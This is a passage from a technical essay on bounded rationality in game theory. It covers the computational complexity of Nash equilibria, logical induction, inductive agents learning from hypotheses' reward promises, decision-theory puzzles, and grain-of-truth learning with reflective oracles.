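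Only one player has to find counting costly. That player uses tit-for-tat, and the other cooperates until the last round and then defects.

The result depends on how the model measures complexity. Here tit-for-tat only copies its input, which counts as zero complexity. If always cooperating counted as less complex than copying, players would switch to it and the threat of punishment would disappear, as it does in Rubinstein's model.

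Halpern and Pass suggest testing their explanation by showing players a counter with the number of rounds left. If people then cooperate less, remembering the round number probably took effort.

### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

A theorist who predicts an equilibrium assumes the players can reach it. Computer scientists ask how long it takes to find one. They usually call a problem tractable if an algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Such algorithms can find an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but nobody has found one that does so for two-player games in general.

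Computer scientists usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest of these. NP-completeness doesn't suit the search for a Nash equilibrium, because NP-complete problems get much of their difficulty from the possibility that no solution exists, and every finite game has an equilibrium. (Finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-complete.) In 1991 Christos Papadimitriou therefore introduced another class, PPAD, for problems in which a particular kind of argument guarantees a solution.

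A vast network consists of points connected by one-way arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. A short program finds the neighbours of any point. One known point has an arrow out but none in. The path that starts there can't go on forever or loop back on itself, so it must end somewhere. The task is to find any point, other than the known one, where a path begins or ends.

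If each point's name has 100 binary digits, there can be about 10³⁰ points, and a computer that followed a billion arrows a second could need 40 trillion years to reach the end. PPAD is the set of search problems that can be efficiently translated into this one. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if every problem in PPAD can be efficiently translated into it, so a fast algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD.

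Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) proved in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete in games with three players. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended this to two players a few months after the proof first circulated. Many had expected two-player games to be easier, partly because when the payoffs are ordinary fractions, these games always have an equilibrium whose probabilities are too.

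The proof builds games whose equilibrium probabilities are the results of arithmetic. A shorter article, also called *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, describes one that multiplies. Players x, y, z and w each choose "stop" or "go", and X, Y and Z are the probabilities that x, y and z go. Player w's expected payoff is X × Y for stopping and Z for going, while z is rewarded for doing the opposite of w. If Z were larger than X × Y, w would go, so z would stop and Z would be 0. If Z were smaller, w would stop, so z would go and Z would be 1. Both cases are contradictions, so Z must equal X × Y in equilibrium. The proof combines many such games to turn a network of arrows into a game whose equilibria show where the paths end.

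Nobody has proved that PPAD-complete problems are hard. They would be easy if P equalled NP, meaning that every problem with easily checked solutions was also easy to solve. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). Even if P and NP were proved different, PPAD-complete problems could still be easy. The evidence that they are hard is that researchers have tried for decades to find fast algorithms for several of them and failed.

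### What this means for equilibrium as a prediction

Daskalakis and colleagues write of equilibrium that "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market." Aaronson adds that anyone who thinks the existence of equilibria matters to debates about free markets should think the difficulty of finding them matters too. The argument applies to games with many actions or players, not to small games such as the two-by-two games in most experiments, which a computer solves at once. In large games, it counts against both of Rubinstein's readings of equilibrium, because players could not work out the equilibrium by reasoning and no process of adjustment could be sure to reach it in a reasonable time.

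Games whose equilibria are hard to compute may be rare or artificial. PPAD-completeness means only that some games are hard if PPAD contains hard problems. The Lemke-Howson algorithm seems to work quickly in practice, though it takes exponential time in the worst case, and randomly generated two-player games are easy to solve. *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (2026) surveys games in which every payoff is 0 or 1. An efficient algorithm exists if each action wins in at most two cases, but finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard if that number can grow with the logarithm of the number of actions.

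Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) weakened this reply in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* by studying small random changes to every payoff in a game. If hard games were isolated coincidences, these changes would usually produce an easy game, as they do for a standard method of solving zero-sum games. The paper proves that no algorithm is always fast on the altered games, unless randomized algorithms can solve every PPAD problem quickly. Small changes to a hard game can therefore leave it hard, although this does not show that markets or auctions are hard games.

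Another reply is that an approximate equilibrium is good enough. With all payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a pair of strategies is an ε-equilibrium if neither player can gain more than ε by switching. Chen and colleagues showed that finding one remains PPAD-complete if ε must shrink in proportion to any fixed power of 1/n, where n is the number of actions.

For a fixed ε, Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found an algorithm that takes about n^(log n/ε²) steps, ignoring a constant in the exponent. With n = 1,000 actions and ε = 0.1, that exponent is in the hundreds. Aviad Rubinstein (not Ariel, whose models appear above) later showed that no algorithm can do much better when ε is small enough, under a stronger assumption about the difficulty of PPAD. Tim Roughgarden's lectures, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), describe this result.

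For a long time, the best polynomial-time guarantee was ε = 1/3. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) reduced it to about 0.31. A player who could still gain 31 percent of the range of payoffs has a strong reason to switch, so approximation at this level does little to support the prediction. Approximation works better in some special kinds of game, such as anonymous games, where players care only how many others choose each action, as drivers do in traffic. For these games, a polynomial-time algorithm exists for any fixed ε. A theorist can also predict correlated equilibrium instead of Nash equilibrium, because it is easier to compute.

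### Asking less of the players

Players who cannot work out a best response might still avoid a worst one. Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding the Worst*, define a worst response as an action that does strictly worse than every other action, given what the other players do. They look for a combination of definite actions in which nobody makes a worst response, but some games have none. For example, suppose players 1, 2 and 3 each choose 0, 1 or 2. Each player's payoff is the remainder when the sum of the three choices and their own player number is divided by 3. The three payoffs are always 0, 1 and 2 in some order, and the player who gets 0 would have got more from either of the other actions.

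Ahunbay and colleagues use groups like this one to encode a logical puzzle. If the players' actions together represent a solution, everyone receives a large bonus and nobody wants to deviate. Otherwise, somebody in every group makes a worst response. Deciding whether everyone in a game can avoid their worst response is therefore as hard as solving such puzzles, which is NP-complete. This holds for any fixed number of actions per player, in games with many players and a compact description of the payoffs. Finding a Nash equilibrium in definite actions is equally hard.

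A player who can see what the others are doing can easily avoid a worst response. Finding actions that let every player do this at once is difficult, but most of the difficulty disappears if a few players can be exceptions. With ten actions each, an efficient randomized algorithm can find a combination in which 90 percent of players avoid their worst response, but it can guarantee best responses for only 10 percent. Choosing every action at random achieves the same on average, since each player then has a nine in ten chance of avoiding the worst action and at least a one in ten chance of choosing the best.

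Using evidence correctly can be just as hard, even for someone acting alone. In Liu (2026), *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, a decision maker knows exactly how a signal arises but not how likely each signal is in each state. For example, an investor may understand a firm's accounting and auditing procedures without knowing how often they produce a favourable report when the firm is in trouble.

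In a simple example, a firm is equally likely to be strong or weak. A weak firm publishes a good report half the time. A strong firm tosses 100 coins and publishes a good report when the results satisfy a known but complicated formula. After a good report, an investor should bet that the firm is strong only if more than half of the roughly 10³⁰ possible results satisfy the formula. Nobody knows a fast way to check this for every formula.

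Liu proves that, unless one action is best in every state, no polynomial-time method always makes the optimal choice under Bayes' rule. The proof assumes that counting problems of this kind are not all easy, which is weaker than assuming that P and NP differ. Accepting an approximately optimal choice does not help if the guarantee must hold after every signal. For example, if the best fixed action is sure to earn at least 60 percent of what the optimal choice would earn, the decision maker can guarantee 60 percent by ignoring the signal, but guaranteeing 61 percent is intractable if P and NP differ. Both results hold even with only two possible signals.

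The problem becomes manageable if the decision maker only has to do well on average over the signals, is allowed a small chance of failure, and faces a limited number of possible signals. They can simulate the process many times in each state, count how often each signal appears, and choose the action that does best according to those counts. The number of simulations required grows in proportion to the number of possible signals. In the example, a few thousand simulated reports would usually be enough. The investor would go wrong only when the formula holds for close to half of the results, and a wrong bet then loses little on average.

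## Deciding without knowing every logical truth

Liu's investor has all the information needed to place the right bet but cannot do the calculation. The same difficulty arises in a much simpler choice. An agent can take either 0.6 for certain or the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. As Savage noted about such bets, an agent that follows standard decision theory would have to compute the digit. Probably no computer could do that here. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) argues that an agent that can't predict such digits better than a coin toss should take the 0.6.

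Under the laws of probability, an agent cannot be unsure of a digit of π, as *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is in fact 1, every statement implies that it is 1, including 1 + 1 = 2, so an agent that is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of the digit. This rules out the obvious reason for valuing the digit at 0.5, which is that it has a probability of ½ of being 1.

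The standard argument for these laws is that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair but together lose money whatever happens. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, object that this test is too strict. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can sell the agent a 50-cent bet on the wrong value, so only an agent that already knows every logical truth is safe.

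It is also unclear what would make ½ the right answer for a single digit. A program that printed the truth would do best on any single question, as in Halpern and Pass's primality game. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, concludes that odds make sense only for a whole class of questions, such as all remote digits of π. Suppose the penalty for each answer is its squared distance from the truth. Always answering ½ gives a penalty of 0.25 per digit, and always answering 1 gives an average penalty of about 0.5. A fast program could improve on 0.25 only by finding a pattern in the digits. The two theories below also judge an agent on a long series of problems, not a single one.

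### Prices for unproved claims

Logical induction, a theory by Garrabrant and colleagues, treats an agent's probabilities as prices. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10 percent. Each day a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements, and the agent sets prices for claims that may not be on the list yet. Programs called traders, which run in polynomial time, buy and sell shares at these prices.

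A trader exploits the agent if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, counting every combination of truth values that the list has not yet ruled out. The agent is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this condition, and derived many other properties from it:

- If the agent kept pricing "the nth decimal digit of π is 7" at 15 cents, a trader could sell a share for every new n and make about 5 cents each time. If nobody can predict the digits efficiently, the price must approach 10 cents.
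- If the price of a claim kept swinging up and down, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. Prices must therefore settle.
- If a fast program produces a series of claims that all turn out to be theorems, a trader could buy them cheaply and wait for the proofs. The agent must learn to trust such claims long before the theorem prover reaches them.

The theory can also handle claims about the agent itself. One example is the claim "today's price for this claim is below 80 cents". Traders should buy if the price is well below 80 cents, because the claim is then true, and sell if the price is above 80 cents, because it is then false. The price therefore converges to 80 cents.

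Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, suggests using logical induction when an agent meets an unfamiliar program. The agent could then assign a usable probability to a claim such as "this program will cooperate" before anyone had proved it. However, the paper that introduced the theory, *Logical Induction*, calls its algorithm impractical. The algorithm uses resources inefficiently, and its guarantees concern the distant future, with poor bounds on when they start to apply.

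A logical inductor also doesn't make decisions, and it is hard to extend it so that it does. In an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast about research on AI risk, Caspar Oesterheld said that someone who ignores a forecast can still find out later whether it was right, but someone who ignores advice to exercise more never learns whether it was good. Similarly, neither a theorem prover nor experience can settle a claim about the reward an untaken action would have brought. An agent could avoid this problem by choosing at random, so that it sometimes takes every action, but Oesterheld and his co-authors did not want rationality to depend on randomizing.

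### Promises and tests

Their theory describes a "boundedly rational inductive agent", here shortened to inductive agent. In each round t, the agent faces a finite set of options, picks one and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. It also states an estimate eₜ of the reward it will get. It never learns what reward the other options would have given, and the theory, unlike regret minimisation, does not assume that they would have given any definite reward.

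The agent considers a set of hypotheses, each of which is a program that recommends an option in every round and promises a reward hₜ for taking it. The set might contain every program of up to 8 megabytes, or every program that runs within some time limit. An inductive agent must meet two requirements.

**No overestimation** requires that the average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds not stay above zero as T grows. The agent may be wrong in any round, but in the long run it must not expect more than it gets on average.

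The coverage requirement applies to any hypothesis that predicts a higher reward than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds. To keep rejecting such a hypothesis, the agent has to test it by taking the option it recommends in some rounds. Each test adds rₜ − hₜ, the reward received minus the reward predicted, to the hypothesis's record. This record must fall towards minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

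Neither requirement is enough on its own. An agent can avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, whatever it chooses. If it always estimates 1, it satisfies coverage without testing anything, since no hypothesis can promise more. An agent that meets both requirements has to look for rewards as high as its hypotheses can reliably deliver.

If the agent simply followed the hypothesis with the highest average reward, an unlucky choice of tests could make a good hypothesis look bad. Suppose each option is a number, and the reward for choosing it is that number. One hypothesis always picks the highest number. Another picks the lowest number above ½, or the highest number if none is above ½. If the agent tests the first only when all the numbers are small, the second will seem better. Promises solve this problem because a hypothesis can promise less when the options are worse, and the agent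 compares each hypothesis's rewards with its own promises. A hypothesis can also specialise in rare problems by promising 0 on all others.

### The bet on π, worked through

Suppose that in round t the agent chooses between a payment equal to the binary digit of π in position 2ᵗ and a sure payment xₜ. The positions grow so quickly that computing the digits soon becomes impossible. Assume that the agent cannot predict them better than chance, which seems likely but is unproven.

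1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly xₜ. Its record is 0 after any number of tests, so it can never fall to minus infinity. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, and from some round on its estimate is at least xₜ.
2. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. Each test pays 0.5 on average, so the record rises by about 0.01 per test. From some round on, the agent's estimate must be at least 0.49. The same argument works for 0.499 and every other number below ½.
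3. In the long run, the agent's estimate is therefore at least ½ or xₜ, whichever is larger. Since it must not overestimate, its average reward has to be at least as high.
4. The agent can earn this much only if it takes the digit when xₜ is below ½ and the sure payment when xₜ is above ½, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

If the sure payment is always 0.6, the agent eventually takes it almost every time. If the payment alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, the agent averages 0.55, compared with 0.45 from always taking the sure payment and 0.5 from always taking the digit. The theory allows the agent to get even the first thousand bets wrong.

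### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues also show how to build an inductive agent. Every hypothesis has an account of virtual money, and in every round the agent holds an auction:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all the money in its account if that is less.
2. The agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder and adopts the bid as its own estimate.
3. The winning hypothesis pays its bid and receives the reward that the agent then gets.
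4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

A hypothesis that promises too much loses money whenever its bid wins, and soon can't bid high. The allowance lets it try again later, in case its losses were bad luck. Each hypothesis's total allowance must grow without limit, while the average amount handed out per round must shrink to zero. No account ever goes from positive to negative, so the hypotheses together can't lose more than they have received, and the agent's total overestimation never exceeds the total allowance.

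Oesterheld and colleagues give 1/(n·i²) as an example of the allowance for hypothesis number i in round n. The table compares it with a more generous schedule that also meets the conditions:

| Allowance | Largest possible average overestimate after 1,000 rounds | Rounds until hypothesis 10 can bid 0.5 from its allowance | The same for hypothesis 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(n·i²) | 0.012 | about 3 × 10²¹ | about 10²¹⁷¹ |
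| 1/(√n·i²) | 0.10 | about 660 | about 6.3 million |

With a larger allowance, an agent can use good hypotheses sooner, but it may also waste more rounds on bad ones. Under the first schedule, an agent whose best hypothesis is hundredth on the list might not use it within the lifetime of the universe, even though the agent satisfies every theorem.

The auction takes little computing. If every hypothesis runs in time proportional to g(t), the whole agent runs in time proportional to g(t) multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer likes. The factor is needed because the agent must keep adding hypotheses over time.

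An inductive agent needs this extra time if it faces real choices and estimates less than 1 infinitely often. If it needed no more time than its hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice in advance. Whenever the agent's estimate was below 1, this hypothesis could promise 1 and recommend a different option. The agent would then reject the hypothesis infinitely often without ever testing it, which violates coverage.

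### What the agent is sure to earn

The argument about π generalises to three guarantees, all for the long-run average:

- If some option pays at least Lₜ in every round, and a hypothesis can find that option and compute Lₜ in time, the agent earns at least the average of Lₜ. In particular, if it can always walk away without a loss, no Dutch book can keep taking its money.
- If some option is a lottery whose expected payoff μₜ a hypothesis can compute, the agent earns at least the average of μₜ, with probability 1.
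- The same holds if the payoffs are not random but merely look random to the agent. This means that no rule the agent has time to apply can pick out rounds in which the option pays more or less than μₜ on average.

An inductive agent is guaranteed only minimum rewards. If an option gives a reward of 1 for solving a puzzle that is too hard for every hypothesis in the set, the agent need not learn to solve it. An inductive agent is much easier to construct than a bounded-optimal program, but the guarantees don't cover how well the agent does in any given round.

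### An offer that pays only if the agent refuses it

Knowing every logical truth can also lead to contradiction. In a problem that Oesterheld and colleagues call the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the agent can take a guaranteed ½ or a box. The box contains 1 if the agent's own program, run on this problem, takes the ½, and is empty otherwise.

No logically omniscient agent can always choose the best option, because it would know what its own program does. If it knew that it would take the sure ½, it would know that the box contained 1 and take the box instead. If it knew that it would take the box, it would know that the box was empty and take the ½.

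Given this offer, an inductive agent learns to refuse the box in almost every round. One hypothesis recommends the sure ½ and promises ½, and the agent always receives that amount when it follows the recommendation, so it must average at least ½. It would fall short of that average if it kept taking the box, which pays nothing whenever the agent takes it. In the auction, a hypothesis that recommends the box loses its whole bid each time it wins.

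The offer is a simpler version of one that *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses to criticise causal decision theory, a leading theory of choice. In the paper's version, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75 percent of the time.

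Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what the agent should expect after learning that it has taken that action. A buyer who takes a box should expect a 25 percent chance that it contains money, so buying is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and the buyer should not buy.

A causal decision theorist considers only what an action causes, and buying a box cannot change what is already in it. The seller filled at least one box whatever she predicted, so the buyer's probabilities that each box contains money add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is ½ or more. Buying that box seems to be worth at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so the buyer takes it and loses 25 cents on average. If the seller offers the day before to cancel the sale for 20 cents, a causal decision theorist who foresees all this will pay, and so lose money for certain.

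A buyer who tosses a coin that the seller can't predict would find money half the time and gain 50 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the seller could watch for coin tosses and empty both boxes if she saw one. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz defends a version of causal decision theory in which an action must still look best at the moment of choice. Buying either box fails this test, because deciding to buy a box is evidence that it is empty. Walking away also fails, because it is evidence that both boxes are full. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision ends, the buyer makes a profit. If she can, this version of the theory recommends no action, but it doesn't recommend a sure loss.

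The two theories also disagree about Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only the closed box. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, since that yields $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains. An inductive agent that faces the problem repeatedly learns to take only the closed box, because that choice keeps paying $1,000,000. Evidential decision theory also recommends taking only the closed box. Philosophers have not settled which choice is rational, and a causal decision theorist can accept every theorem about inductive agents and still deny that these agents are rational.

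### A folk theorem without a future

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for two inductive agents who play the same game in every round. An outcome is strictly individually rational if it gives each player more than the most they could guarantee themselves with a definite action. For every such outcome, there are two inductive agents whose play settles as close to it as desired. Conversely, any two inductive agents whose hypotheses include the simplest fixed rules each earn, in the long run, at least the amount they could guarantee themselves this way.

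In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation qualifies, because 3 is more than the 1 that defecting guarantees. (The theory needs rewards between 0 and 1, but dividing every payoff by 5 changes nothing.) Two agents can reach it as follows:

1. Both always estimate their reward at 2.
2. In a randomly chosen 90 percent of rounds, both cooperate and neither tests any hypothesis.
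3. In the other rounds, one agent tests hypotheses while the other defects. The two agents take turns as tester, and the tester cooperates half the time and defects half the time. Each of these actions tests every hypothesis that recommended it and promised more than 2.

A tester facing a defector gets 0 or 1. Any hypothesis that promised more than 2 falls short by more than 1 in each test, so its record declines without limit and the agent may keep rejecting it. Each agent averages 2.875, which is above its estimate of 2. Both requirements therefore hold, and the designer can make the share of cooperative rounds as close to 100 percent as they want. The hypotheses must not be able to predict the test rounds, or one could promise more than 2 only in cooperative rounds and never face a test.

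This result resembles the folk theorem for repeated games, but it does not rely on the threat of later punishment, because an inductive agent cares only about the reward in the current round. The agent cooperates because every hypothesis that predicted a higher reward for defecting has done badly when tested. The result is therefore about learning to cooperate in the one-shot game.

The theorem's weakness is that the two agents have to be matched to each other. In the construction, they share their random choices, and each one defects exactly when the other is testing. The theorem shows that such pairs exist, but it doesn't show that agents built separately would cooperate. It also allows lopsided results. In matching pennies, a player who always shows the same side can lose every time, so the guaranteed amount is 0. The theorem therefore permits a pair in which one agent wins 99 percent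 of the rounds, although in equilibrium each wins half.

Oesterheld described two simpler cases on AXRP. An inductive agent that plays an exact copy of itself learns to cooperate. Whenever a hypothesis that recommends defection wins one agent's auction, its copy wins the other's, so defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 3. This result no longer holds if hypotheses can make their recommendations independently of the other agent, for example by using separate random numbers. If the opponent cooperates with probability q regardless, defecting yields 1 + 4q and cooperating yields 3q, so a hypothesis that recommends defection can outbid the rest and deliver the reward it promised. In Oesterheld's experiments, which used fairly simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect. It is still unclear whether cooperation can arise without careful tuning.

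### Exploration, myopia and later work

An inductive agent never stops experimenting. To test a hypothesis, it has to do what the hypothesis recommends, whereas a logical inductor can give an unproven trader a tiny sum that hardly moves the prices. However bad the results, the agent must keep testing any hypothesis that still predicts a higher reward than the agent itself estimates. The tests become rarer, but the theory doesn't protect the agent from a test that could do irreparable harm.

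The agent is also myopic. If a blue box gives a high reward today but lowers rewards for the next thousand rounds, the agent should take it. Oesterheld suggested having hypotheses predict the total of present and future rewards, with later rewards counting for less, and paying the winners gradually. But a hypothesis with a good hundred-round plan could not be sure of winning the next hundred auctions, and a bad hypothesis might take over halfway through. Oesterheld had not worked out this version in detail.

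*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that do plan ahead. These agents predict their own actions along with everything else, so what an agent learns about itself can be evidence about others. An agent that knows it is playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical copy expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. The agents also consider simpler worlds more probable. A world with two similar agents takes less information to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so the agents start out expecting some similarity.

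These agents learn to predict one another if their priors contain a grain of truth, which here means that they give positive probability to the world the agents are actually in, including the agents themselves. Each agent then chooses the best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices and the others' are related. Meulemans and colleagues show that a very broad prior can meet this condition by using reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that no real computer could implement. Their agents can look further ahead than inductive agents, but only because they have no limit on computation.

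## Agents that predict agents that predict them

If two programs each begin by predicting the other in the obvious way, by running a copy of it, neither ever acts. Rowena's program starts a copy of Colin's, which starts a copy of Rowena's, which starts another copy of Colin's, and so on. Level-k models end this regress by having players stop after a few steps. Oesterheld and colleagues' inductive agents avoid it by testing promises about rewards instead of modelling the opponent.

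### Why perfect prediction fails

A better method than simulation would not solve the problem. In 1987 Ken Binmore argued that perfect prediction is impossible for any computer program that also takes part in the game. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates the difficulty with matching pennies, a game in which Rowena wants the coins to match and Colin wants them to differ. Both players are programs with unlimited computing power, and each has read the other's code.

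No program can predict every program it might play against. Suppose Rowena's program could, and always showed the side it predicted. Colin's program could then run Rowena's program on Colin's own code and show the opposite side. Rowena's program would therefore either predict the wrong side or never reach a prediction.

Extra computational power does not help players predict each other if both have it. For example, a device that could tell whether any ordinary program ever stops would let a player predict ordinary programs, but not an opponent with the same device.

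### A grain of truth

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked whether players could learn to predict one another from experience. In their model, the same players repeat a game forever, see every past action and know their own payoffs. Each player starts with a prior over the strategies the others might be using, updates it by Bayes' rule, and chooses the best response to the resulting beliefs. The prior must contain a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

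Kalai and Lehrer proved that play then comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. For any ε > 0, there is a time after which the players behave almost as they would in an equilibrium where nobody can gain more than ε by switching strategies.

Even a tiny grain is enough. Suppose Colin follows a deterministic strategy to which Rowena gave a prior probability of one in a million. Whenever she gives his actual move a probability of ½ or less, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability she gives his true strategy. That probability can't exceed 1, so she can be this wrong at most 19 times, however long the game lasts.

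A player may still be wrong about situations that never arise, as in a self-confirming equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer showed that such mistakes do not matter in this setting, because some Nash equilibrium leads to the same play.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example from the 1993 article. The players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma consider only grim-trigger strategies with an expiry date, which cooperate until a chosen round, or forever, and defect permanently from that round or after any earlier defection. If Rowena strongly expects Colin to start defecting in round 10, her best response may be to start in round 9, which is another strategy of the same kind. The players' best responses are therefore always among the strategies they consider. Whether they cooperate forever or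 eventually defect depends on their priors, and the theorem does not favour either result.

### Why the condition is hard to meet

The players need sets of strategies that already contain the best responses to beliefs about those same sets, and few sets do. Suppose Colin's best response is missing from the set that Rowena considers. She can add it, but this changes her beliefs and perhaps her own best response, which may now be missing from the set that Colin considers. If he adds it, his best response may change in turn.

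John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 how easily this fails. In games like matching pennies, no set of strategies has all of these properties:

- **Learnability:** players learn to predict one another's actions.
- **Symmetry:** the set contains simple variations on its members, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
- **Purity:** for every randomized strategy, the set contains a definite strategy that takes only actions to which the randomized one gives more than some minimum probability.
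- **Consistency:** the set always contains a nearly best response.

To see the conflict in its simplest form, suppose Rowena's best response is a definite strategy in the set. By symmetry, the set also contains a strategy that shows the opposite side from hers after every history. If Colin uses it, Rowena loses every round. But she should have learned to predict his strategy and begun to win, so hers was not a best response. The purity condition prevents the players from avoiding this conflict by using randomized strategies.

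Dean Foster and Peyton Young found another obstacle in 2001. Suppose the payoffs in a repeated game of matching pennies differ from the standard ones by tiny random amounts, drawn from a continuous range before play begins. A rational player randomizes only if heads and tails seem exactly equally good. With these payoffs, the probability of that is zero, so both players choose heads or tails without randomizing. If they could predict each other, the loser would switch, so they never learn to predict each other and never reach equilibrium.

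### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues overcome the regress with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that every program can query. A query consists of a number p and a description of some program M, which may itself query the oracle. The oracle answers yes if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and no if the probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

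Letting the oracle randomize removes the paradox. Suppose M queries the oracle on whether M will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 1 exactly when the answer is no. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x is below ½, M's probability is above ½, so the oracle must always answer yes, making x = 1. If x is above ½, M's probability is below ½, so the oracle must always answer no, making x = 0. Both cases are contradictions, so x must be ½.

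A player can use the oracle to choose an action. Let h and t be the expected payoffs from heads and tails, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The player describes a program that outputs 1 with probability (h − t + 1)/2, which is above ½ exactly when heads is better. The player then asks the oracle whether this probability is above ½ and shows heads if the answer is yes. Because each player only asks the oracle a single question, no player has to simulate another.

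In matching pennies, let r and q be the probabilities that Rowena and Colin show heads, and let a win be worth 1:

1. Heads is worth q to Rowena and tails 1 − q, so her program outputs 1 with probability q.
2. Heads is worth 1 − r to Colin and tails r, so his program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.
3. If r were above ½, the oracle would have to answer no to Colin, so q would be 0. It would then have to answer no to Rowena, so r would be 0, which is a contradiction.
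4. If r were below ½, the same steps would give q = 1 and r = 1, another contradiction. So r = ½.
5. The oracle may randomize its answer to Rowena only if q is also exactly ½.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist, and that players who choose this way are in a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their questions correctly. The players' randomness comes from the randomness in the oracle's answers.

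Any Nash equilibrium can arise from some reflective oracle. When Rowena and Colin choose where to meet, one oracle sends both to A, another sends both to B, and a third sends each of them to A a third of the time. The players cannot settle for themselves which equilibrium they reach. Consulting the same oracle gives them the mutual consistency that equilibrium theory normally assumes, but it does not remove the work of finding an equilibrium. For suitable finite sets of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues construct the correct answers by finding a Nash equilibrium of a specially built game, which is probably intractable for large games.

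### A set that contains its own best responses

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used reflective oracles to construct a large set of strategies with a grain of truth. The set contains every strategy that a program with access to a particular reflective oracle can carry out, including all those that ordinary computers can. A program with the oracle can also compute a best response to beliefs about the set, so that response is in the set too.

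*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) applies this to agents who do not know what game they are playing. Each agent uses Thompson sampling, which means it draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if the hypothesis were true, then updates its beliefs and draws again. In any computable game, the probability that each agent is within ε of a best response approaches 1. The random draws matter because an ordinary Bayesian agent may believe that an unfamiliar action would be disastrous, and so never try it.

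The 2016 work left Kalai and Lehrer's original question partly open, because Kalai and Lehrer's players maximise expected payoff without any artificial exploration. Wyeth and colleagues prove that such players can also have a grain of truth and approach equilibrium in known repeated games. They also give fuller proofs for unknown games that never repeat, in which the agents may not know at first that other players exist.

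Nachbar's result does not apply to their set because the set violates purity. It contains a randomized strategy that goes through a list of all programs, one per round, and uses the oracle to do the opposite of what that round's program would do. Every deterministic strategy in the set is on the list, so in at least one round it takes an action that the randomized strategy never takes in that round.

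Foster and Young's result does not apply because the set of possible games is countable, which rules out arbitrary small changes to the payoffs. The oracle can also make heads and tails exactly equal in value. Some programs on the list never produce an answer, and the oracle chooses the probabilities of their actions, which affects the players' beliefs. The solution therefore depends on an exact balance that the players could not produce alone.

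Wyeth and colleagues stress that some of these strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce approximations that converge to the right answer, but nobody can tell how close the current one is. For example, to guess whether a program will ever stop, one can run it and answer no until it stops, then switch to yes. The guess is eventually right for every program, but nobody can be sure that a no is final. An agent built this way would have to act on answers that might later change, with no bound on the error or the waiting time. The theorem shows that consistent beliefs are possible but gives no practical way to compute them.

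The players must also share one oracle, and different reflective oracles can give different answers. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to justify for people. They speculate that it may suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

### Cutting the nesting short

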